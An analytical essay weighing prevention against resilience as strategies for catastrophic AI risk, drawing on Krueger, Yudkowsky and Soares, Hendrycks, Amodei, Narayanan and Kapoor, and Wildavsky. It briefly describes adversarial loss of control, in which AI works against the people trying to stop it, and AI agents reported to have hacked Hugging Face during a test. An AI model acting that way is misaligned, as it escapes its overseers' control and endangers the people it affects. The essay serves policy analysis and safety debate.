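# Resilience or prevention as a strategy against catastrophic AI risk

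## Prevention, resilience and the routes to an AI catastrophe

Prevention and resilience are two strategies for reducing the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a societal or global disaster. People who favour prevention want to stop these disasters from starting, mostly by controlling which AI systems companies and governments build and who can use them. People who favour resilience expect some of those controls to fail, and want societies to be able to withstand and recover from severe shocks from any source. Many of them would start by reducing dependence on long supply chains and centralised infrastructure. The two strategies are compatible in principle, so much of the dispute is about which deserves additional money and political effort, and whether pursuing one hinders the other.

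Suppose, for example, that attackers use an AI model to find several flaws in control software that electricity companies across Europe share. One winter evening, they use these flaws to disconnect power stations and substations in a dozen countries within a few minutes. The remaining plants cannot meet demand, and most of the continent loses power.

The case is invented, though parts of it have precedents. In November 2026 the European Commission confirmed that attackers had used AI tools against the EU's own systems (ABC News, *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says*, 2026). The reported targets were systems such as translation and payroll tools, not the power supply. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska (2026), describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025 against 30 wind and solar installations and a large heat and power plant.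 An engineer quoted in *Ireland could face ‘total blackout’ after coordinated power grid sabotage, expert warns* (O’Keeffe, 2026) thinks that simultaneous attacks on major assets could overwhelm the Irish grid despite its safety margins.

### What each strategy acts on

Preventive measures aim to stop anyone from building or releasing a dangerous AI system or capability, or to stop the system from misbehaving. In the blackout case, the developer could test the model for skill at finding software flaws before releasing it, train it to refuse requests to find them, or give it only to grid operators and other defenders for the first few months. A government could make any of these measures compulsory. If one of them works, the attackers never get their list of flaws.

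Resilience is the capacity of a society to withstand, limit and recover from a shock once it has begun. Planning for it assumes that attackers already have the information they need. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, sorts resilience measures into four functions: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. In a cyberattack, a second login check keeps intruders out of some accounts (resist). Separate networks confine the damage, and backup equipment keeps critical operations going (absorb). Engineers rebuild the control systems from offline copies (recover), and incident reports help other operators fix the same vulnerabilities (adapt).

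Definitions of prevention and resilience overlap on the first of these functions. A login check acts before any lights go out, and if it works there is no shock to recover from. Writers on resilience nevertheless count such measures as resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue for putting resilience first, define it to include anything that makes harm less likely when a shock occurs. EU law goes further. Its definition of the resilience of critical entities, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces in *Resilience*, begins with the ability to "prevent" an incident.

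A workable rule is that prevention acts on the AI and resilience acts on what surrounds it. The newsletter *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* similarly distinguishes safeguards, which apply to the AI model, from adaptation, which mostly takes effect downstream of it. By this rule, the login check is resilience because it strengthens the electricity company without changing the model. So is DNA order screening, in which companies that make DNA check each order for dangerous sequences. Bengio and colleagues also list outside audits that flag risks before an AI system's deployment as a resilience measure, but those belong to prevention. An emergency shutdown of an AI system that is already causing damage is harder to classify because it acts on the AI, but it fits better with resilience because its purpose is to limit the damage. These choices matter later, since advocates of either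 strategy can make its record look better by claiming the borderline measures.

### Six routes to catastrophe

The worst outcome considered in this debate is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent human disempowerment. Most disasters, even very large ones, are less severe. Writers on AI risk describe several routes by which AI could contribute to either kind.

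The blackout is a case of misuse, in which people use a capable AI system to do harm and the system may do exactly what they ask. The other standard example is a biological attack. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Accidents in tightly connected systems can happen without an attacker. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes AI agents that interact faster than people can supervise them, or that compete for energy or financial liquidity until it runs out. Trading algorithms, which can move share prices very fast, are an imperfect small-scale analogue. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) cites a later analysis that traced most of the small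 "flash crashes" to one large order each, with no cascade involved.

War between great powers could start through error or escalation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe an example of each. In the first, a faulty early-warning system leads a nuclear power to launch what it believes is a retaliation. In the second, a conventional proxy war grows into a nuclear one. AI could plausibly contribute to either, by raising the false alarm or by leaving commanders less time to think.

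A small group could also use AI to seize power. Rulers have so far needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order. AI systems that did their work would weaken that check, and the takeover might not disrupt basic services such as electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power among the serious risks of AI, but they mean a slower economic process and doubt that it would be existential.

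Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. In the sudden version, a system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher calls this adversarial loss of control and distinguishes it from the accidental kind, which ends when someone breaks the connections that sustain it.

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to rely on AI instead of people. No single event marks it. People might lose the skills to manage without AI, or the ability to agree to switch it off.

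### Brittle supply chains and centralised infrastructure

Several of these routes do most of their damage through the systems that deliver electricity, food, medicine and data, so the design of those systems affects how far a disruption spreads. A supply chain is brittle when the failure of one stage quickly stops the stages after it. This tends to happen when few firms can do that stage's work, buyers hold little stock, and a replacement takes months to build or certify. For example, a factory with two days' stock of a part and only one supplier will stop on the third day after deliveries end.

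Infrastructure is centralised when many users depend on a few facilities, operators or pieces of software. A chokepoint is a stage run by so few actors that whoever controls it can stop the rest of the process. Centralisation often saves money, and a large operator can afford better security than a small one. But it also lets an attacker harm many users by hitting only a few targets. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue more generally that leverage, where one step greatly increases the damage, is more common in systems designed to concentrate power or control.

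Brittleness and centralisation often go together, but they are different. A single national grid operator with spare transformers and practised restart crews is centralised but fairly tough. If a thousand small utilities all run the same vulnerable software, they look decentralised, yet one flaw can bring them all down. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

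Several backups can fail at once because they all depend on the same thing, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A hospital's diesel generator and emergency radio are separate devices, but if both need fuel from a depot with electric pumps, a power cut that stops the pumps can eventually disable both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) concludes that an assessor learns more from the dependencies behind protections than from the number of protections. For the same reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

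### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that harmful events happen all the time but almost none could kill everyone. They attribute this to three layers of defence that a threat has to break through. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen, response makes it less likely to become global, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction. Resilience comes from people living scattered over the planet, some of them with years of stored food.

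They use "resilience" much more narrowly than the rest of the debate does. Restoring power after the European blackout would count as response. Resilience, their third layer, would matter only if the collapse had spread across the world and threatened human survival. They admit that the boundaries between layers are not crisp and that one activity can help at several stages.

The layers give a simple formula. Let *c* be the probability that a threat gets past prevention, *g* the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction from that threat is

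*c* × *g* × *e*.

With illustrative values of 10%, 20% and 5%, the product is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves the product, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing layers by how many times a given budget can halve the probability of a breach. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% and people can do little to lower it, so the money should go to deflection beforehand and to food production afterwards.

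For threats that every layer has a decent chance of stopping, they recommend defence in depth, which means arranging several layers of protection so that one can hold when another fails. They argue that spending on any single layer brings diminishing returns as the cheap improvements run out. But spreading the money is best only when the total budget is fairly large, and a small budget may do the most good in one layer. The model leaves out interactions between layers. In a pandemic, for example, travel restrictions could slow both the spread of the disease and the research on a treatment.

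### Probability of catastrophe and recoverability

Extinction is only one of the existential outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki use a two-term version of the same idea that also covers irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Let *p* be the probability of a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI. Let *Q* be recoverability, the probability that such a catastrophe, once it has happened, does not become existential. Then

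existential risk through catastrophe = *p* × (1 − *Q*).

This is true by the definition of conditional probability, and it does not determine the values or show what causes what. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, so the figures below are illustrative.

| Case | *p* | *Q* | Existential risk through catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| Halve the probability of catastrophe | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
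| Improve recoverability | 10% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Prevent mainly recoverable catastrophes | 5% | 84% | 0.8% |
| Suffer additional recoverable catastrophes | 20% | 95% | 1% |

The second and third rows give the same answer because raising *Q* from 90% to 95% halves the chance of failing to recover. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer either strategy. Choosing between them would require separate evidence that one strategy's halving is cheaper or more feasible.

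*p* corresponds to prevention and *Q* to resilience only if "resilience" is used in the narrow sense of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. Resilience in the ordinary sense can also lower *p*. If grid engineers restore power across Europe in two days, for example, the attack never becomes a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

The fourth row illustrates a caveat that Sienicki and Sienicki attach to *Q*. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and 10 of those 100 end in an existential outcome. A government then adopts a measure that prevents 50 of the catastrophes, 48 recoverable and 2 existential. Of the 50 that remain, 42 are recoverable and 8 are existential. Existential risk has fallen from 1% to 0.8%, yet *Q* has dropped from 90% to 84%. The ability to recover hasn't worsened; *Q* dropped because the measure prevented a larger share of the recoverable catastrophes (48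 of 90) than of the existential ones (2 of 10).

In the last row, by contrast, another 100 futures suffer a catastrophe and all of them recover. *Q* rises to 95%, but existential risk stays at 1% and catastrophes become twice as common. A rise in *Q* alone is therefore poor evidence that a resilience policy has worked.

The product leaves out some existential outcomes. Gradual disempowerment or a quiet seizure of power could become permanent without any acute disaster, so Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for such cases. If that term were 2%, total existential risk at the starting point would be 3%. Even perfect recovery from every catastrophe would leave the 2%, which stockpiles and spare transformers can't reduce. For gradual disempowerment, Sienicki and Sienicki instead propose protections such as keeping human expertise in use and preserving people's right to contest decisions.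 These may have to be in place well before anything looks like a crisis.

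## The case for putting prevention first

In January 2026 the organisers of a study on human resilience in the AI age asked how societies should prepare, and more than 200 people answered. David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that the questions seemed to assume humans would continue to exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years unless the world changes course, and he thinks disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. He wrote that all other work on resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct, so the main task now is an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. He argued that other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

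Krueger's statement is only a few paragraphs long. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some outcomes of AI development are irreversible.
2. A sufficiently capable hostile AI system would defeat anything people did after it began to act.
3. Resilience has value only if people survive to use it.
4. So stopping anyone from building such a system comes before resilience.

Extinction is irreversible by definition. It is less obvious that disempowerment could be permanent, because people would still be alive to object. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could push companies and armies to hand decisions to AI, until people would lose their livelihoods if the systems were switched off. It also warns that there may be only one chance to avoid a faster loss of control.

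The case for putting prevention first depends mostly on the claim that later measures would fail. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends this claim in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, which nothing can stop, and everyone else, whom a good password will stop. As the joke implies, ordinary security assumes that you know what is on your side (your spam filter isn't working against you), that attackers won't spend a state's resources on you in particular, and that the legal order will outlast the attack. A hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would violate all of these assumptions, and engineers restarting a power grid rely on much the same ones.

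This is an analogy, and the word "sufficiently" makes the premise nearly true by definition because it assumes an AI that can defeat every countermeasure. It is still unclear whether anyone will build such an AI, or how soon. Current systems do sometimes escape their limits. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) cites AI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in summer 2026 during a test run by OpenAI. That is evidence that containment can fail, but not that the failure is irreversible.

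The claim about survival is true but doesn't by itself settle which strategy should come first, because resilience would still be worth having in every future without extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that hostile AI has a 30% chance of causing extinction however resilient societies are, and that other catastrophes have a 2% chance of becoming existential. Perfect resilience would remove 2 percentage points of risk, while a campaign for a fully effective ban would remove 3, even with only a one in ten chance of success. If the 30% were 1% instead, the same campaign would remove 0.1 points, while a resilience programme that only halved the other risk would remove 1. Krueger's ranking therefore makes sense at his own odds, even if a ban is unlikely. Someone who puts the odds far lower could accept all three premises and still spend the next dollar on resilience.

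### The argument from speed

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. In about mid-2025, the AI Futures Project expected this comparison to fail within 2 to 10 years because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if all this work sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

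Much of the dispute is about who has to adopt AI before it becomes dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals and courts, which have been slow to use complex prediction tools. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement. It argues that the most important early users are the AI companies themselves, which are lightly regulated and good at using AI, so caution at hospitals does not slow the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because real-world testing is slow and risky. The AI Futures Project responds that teenagers learn to drive in months, so the limit is how efficiently AI learns from data, which can improve.

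If the AI Futures Project is right about how fast AI will advance, defences could be outdated before they are in place. Large electrical transformers can take years to replace. A grid operator that ordered spares and new control systems today would be planning for today's AI, but might face much more capable AI by the time they arrived.

Progress since 2025 supports part of the forecast. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at these companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without human involvement, but might soon be able to. Both camps predicted the steady growth of automation so far, so it doesn't settle their disagreement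 about what happens once people are no longer involved.

The speed of AI progress is also a problem for prevention. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a very slow-speaking character in *The Lord of the Rings*. If AI advances too quickly for a programme of grid repairs to finish in time, governments may also be too slow to agree on a treaty.

### Technologies that leave only prevention

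The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) without assuming a hostile AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His best-known example is "easy nukes", an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from metal, glass and a source of electricity. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 attackers, who could destroy cities faster than anyone could rebuild them.

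Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. He also considers restricting the technology itself and reducing the number of people with destructive motives. All four measures act before an attack. He defines devastation as the death of roughly 15% of the world's population, or something comparable. This is well short of extinction, so a society could recover from one such event, but not if the attacks kept coming.

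Whether AI belongs in this category depends largely on whether attack stays easier than defence. Hendrycks and colleagues think it will in biology, where a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and in infrastructure, where operators can leave software unpatched for years or decades. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. The surveillance Bostrom proposes would have to cover almost everyone to find 8,000 attackers, and a government could use it to make its own rule permanent.

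### Four kinds of prevention

People who agree on prevention disagree about how to do it, and their proposals rest on quite different assumptions.

Technical alignment means designing and training AI systems so that they pursue the goals people intend. It is enough only if researchers find a reliable method before dangerous systems arrive and can check that it worked, and if every capable developer uses it. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and that the chance of disaster is not fixed but depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction.

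Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should halt development. Their book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, require advance reports of runs above 10²², and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in facilities open to a new international agency. The draft labels these numbers as guesses. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against smaller steps that only keep the option of a shutdown open, because they doubt the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

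A halt like this depends on the great powers coming to believe in the danger, inspectors being able to find violations, and governments acting on them. Another page on the site, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, calls for strict enforcement, including against states that refuse to join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published a more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). According to the plan, the measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them at once, but the political will to do so does not yet exist.

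Licensing and nonproliferation allow some development to continue. A licence is official permission to build or release a system. Nonproliferation is the wider set of policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips and measures to prevent theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Both rely on officials to recognise dangerous systems and on the permitted developers not to cause the catastrophe themselves, as Krueger fears they might. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nonproliferation is brittle.

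Deterrence between states is the most unusual of the four. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals lose out whether it succeeds or loses control of the system, so they have reason to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying, move on to corrupting training runs or hacking power supplies, and bomb data centres as a late resort. The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter states from making the bid. It works only if rivals can see each other's projects and can reliably disable them without starting a war, which could itself lead to catastrophe. The proposal also includes understandings not to fortify data centres, because making them more resilient would weaken prevention.

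Hendrycks and colleagues combine this deterrence with nonproliferation aimed at terrorists and with competitiveness, which includes adopting AI in the armed forces and making more chips at home in case of trouble over Taiwan. Unlike a ban, the package lets states keep developing and using AI as long as they don't seek dominance. It relies more on rivals' fear of one another than on a promise to stop. The three argue that a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of cheating. This is a good objection to a pledge but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares's draft, which provides for inspections and action against violators, although governments would still have to sign it.

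### Does prevention have to succeed every time?

A common objection to prevention is that a single failure is enough for disaster. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* concedes much of this. It says that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons anyway, and that one rogue superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. Even a ban with only a 2% chance of failing each year would have an 18% chance of failing at least once in ten years and a 64% chance in fifty.

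But MIRI's plan would postpone superintelligence only until researchers have developed adequate safeguards, so the ban need not last fifty years. Over a short period, even imperfect enforcement helps a lot. Cutting the annual risk from 2% to 1%, for example, lowers the ten-year risk from 18% to about 10%. Imperfect enforcement helps less if the ban has no end date, because the risk keeps accumulating, particularly if better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

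How much the objection matters also depends on what happens after a failure. In the European blackout, if prevention fails, engineers have a hard job that they can probably do, so relying on prevention alone would be foolish. Against an AI that defeats every later countermeasure, resilience would also have to succeed every time, and its chances would be worse than prevention's.

### Acting on unknown odds

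Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different problem, which is that nobody has the data or a precise model to estimate the risk of human extinction by AI. Insurers, by comparison, can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes. Estimates of extinction risk are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, unlike nuclear war, meaning that the true risk might be zero.

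The AI Futures Project doubts that the contrast holds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed tenfold. It also cites early March 2020, when some commentators extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 and others thought a global disaster unlikely because such things rarely happen. Waiting for certainty was the wrong policy. The AI Futures Project admits that some scares prove unfounded, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, but argues that being very unsure whether something is safe is no reason to treat it as safe.

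I think this reply is correct but incomplete. Waiting preserves options, because a government can end a halt that proves unnecessary, whereas building might cause an extinction that it cannot undo. The decision also doesn't require an exact probability. Suppose a halt would do one hundredth as much harm as the catastrophe. It is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point, so a government only needs to know whether the reduction is larger than that.

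Informed people disagree, however. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and calculations put the real risk below that. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence. A halt could also do permanent harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and warns that holding back could leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Unknown odds are a good reason for caution, but they don't show that a worldwide ban is the right amount of caution.

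### Proposals for a halt in late 2026

By late 2026, slowing AI development had support inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of development. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slower development in September.

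Amodei calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes instead that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve its successors, and has committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, by about two weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström argues that slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping, and compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

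Some legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed bills to stop superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The American bill would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than the ability to destroy humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some in the technology industry also oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, according to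 Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Such an agreement looked distant that autumn. Aguirre notes that at the UN in September, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Lifland would first pause AI research in the United States, to buy time and show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

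## The case for putting resilience first

The main argument for resilience predates modern AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two strategies against danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harms, usually through a central authority that regulates what people may try. Resilience means letting many people try things, noticing what goes wrong and recovering from it. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually better.

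The choice depends on how well people can foresee the danger. In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how likely it is and which remedy works. Resilience requires general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and energy, that people can use against unexpected problems. The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book and four others, summarises the rule that anticipation is the better choice only if the danger is predictable and people know what to do about it. Otherwise, they should rely more on resilience, because a preventive measure may do more harm than good. Grid engineers know, for example, that ice brings down power lines and that stronger pylons help. But they can't list every flaw that an AI model might find in their control software, so by this rule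 they should put more effort into restoring power.

Wildavsky still saw a role for prevention. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he called the choice a matter of balance and warned that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond. He proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they came. For energy, this meant using several sources, so that trouble with one would not stop the others. He feared that trying to prevent every conceivable harm would raise costs until only large organisations could compete, and that these would all respond to a surprise in the same wrong way.

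Short thinks Wildavsky went too far. Wildavsky argued that society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, so the safety benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers. Short replies that some of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health, which is itself a form of anticipation. He also warns that some damage, such as that to the biosphere, may pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, and that those who suffer from an error are often not those who made it.

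### Choosing a policy when experts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI. They start by predicting that experts will keep disagreeing about its risks, because some see a general-purpose technology like electricity and others a potential superintelligence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they observe that people with contradictory worldviews can each find their own self-evident. Compromise is difficult because the same measure can reduce one risk and increase another. Limiting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it concentrates the market and exposes many users to the same flaws.

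Governments could try to decide by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value and choosing the policy with the highest total. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the probabilities, and they also think analysts can't be sure whether a given restriction would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Analysts also disagree about how to value the outcomes, because someone who counts every person who might ever live can give extinction so much weight that nothing else matters.

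Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the same objection applies to letting AI companies proceed unrestricted, because people who reasonably believe that these companies are endangering them have not agreed to that risk.

They conclude that governments should prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove false. They call this robustness, though the word also has more formal definitions. Keeping spare transformers is clearly robust, since they are useful after a cyberattack, a storm or a war. A worldwide halt to AI development is not, because it would sacrifice large benefits if the danger turned out not to exist.

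This rule is sensible for cheap measures but questionable in emergencies, because it would also have ruled out closing schools in March 2020, when nobody could be sure how dangerous COVID-19 was.

### Four ways to govern a new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor place resilience among the alternatives using a scheme from *Resilience: A New Tool in the Risk Governance Toolbox for Emerging Technologies* (2017), by the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. The scheme has four approaches, each with an example of where it should dominate.

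| Approach | What a government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Estimates risks in advance and reduces them to an acceptable level | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Restricts a technology until someone shows that it is safe | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
| Liability | Makes those responsible pay for harm they have caused | A self-driving car accident |
| Resilience | Prepares to limit harm and recover from it | Artificial intelligence |

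Risk analysis and precaution try to prevent harm, while liability and resilience deal with harm that has happened. Marchant and Stevens want governments to combine all four. Their resilience measures include stockpiles, redundant systems, kill switches and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly, because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. They think liability works better, but victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful development.

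In 2017 Marchant and Stevens kept AI out of the table's precaution row because they considered the danger from superintelligence too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits. They put modified flu viruses in that row because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible, and they wrote that such harms make the case for acting beforehand much stronger. Anyone who now thinks that superintelligence is close, and that losing control of it would be permanent, could accept their whole scheme and move the most advanced AI systems to the precaution row. The ASU College of Law, where both work, states in its summary of the article that resilience should not entirely replace risk analysis and precaution.

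### Four groups of resilience policies

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their own proposals into four groups:

- **Broad social resilience:** protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Technical and institutional capacity:** research on AI risks, more technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers, international cooperation and AI literacy.
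- **Defences that help whatever AI becomes:** early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software developers and other defenders to use AI.
- **Openness and competition:** open release of models, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

They call every group except openness and competition "no regret", meaning that its policies will help however AI develops, and they hope both camps can support these policies. That seems realistic, but agreeing on the policies does not settle which should come first. A policy can be useful in every future and still be less useful than something else the same money could buy. Several of the policies would also help prevention. For instance, inspectors enforcing a halt would need transparent developers, international cooperation and whistleblowers.

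Narayanan and Kapoor admit, however, that openness and competition might make a superintelligence harder to control, so by their own rule these policies are not robust. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously for now and being ready to change course. A government can change its competition policy or the number of regulators, but changing course on openness would stop only future releases. The government could not recall copies of a model already released, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that nobody can control the spread of open models.

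### Nonproliferation and its single chokepoint

In a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan defended their position against the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had accepted their view that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought AI's unpredictable risks could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release.

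Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Nuclear nonproliferation has been at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI. The methods are well known, and openly available models follow the best private ones within months, so nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most. For a longer delay, governments would have to license models, restrict open releases and perhaps control what researchers can publish. Even then, one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the system, and the damage would be greater if societies had neglected their other defences.

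Advocates of a halt would answer that advanced chips are a physical bottleneck, though one that weakens as training becomes more efficient. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore have a good argument against relying on this bottleneck for decades, but a weaker one against using it briefly. A few months could be enough for power companies to repair flaws that a new model can find. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that well-designed testing before release could give defenders more time.

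They also point to the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case shows that controls can hurt defenders. But encryption mainly protects people, so its history is weak evidence about technologies that help attackers more than defenders.

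### Software flaws and synthetic DNA

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the AI model because the model often lacks the information to determine what its user intends. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. An email filter has more information because it can check for suspicious patterns, and web browsers can block the fake site the message links to.

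Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence that such defences can keep up comes from automated bug-finding. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it crash, and symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would lead to each part of the code. The two writers say both kinds of tool have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. Language models build on this work, so Kapoor and Narayanan question whether the models warrant extraordinary controls.

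Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the earlier transitions "were not smooth or painless". For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The example also leaves out a step that would matter in the European blackout. After someone finds a flaw, a power station stays vulnerable until its operator installs the repair, which can take years. Kapoor and Narayanan do count power grids, hospitals and schools among the systems at real risk. They want investment in AI-assisted testing there, and they want rewards for experts who report flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products.

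They treat biological attacks the same way. To make a weapon, an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. DNA companies could screen orders more carefully, governments could track access to dangerous materials, and trusted experts could try to evade these checks to find the gaps. These measures would work equally well against an attacker who never used AI.

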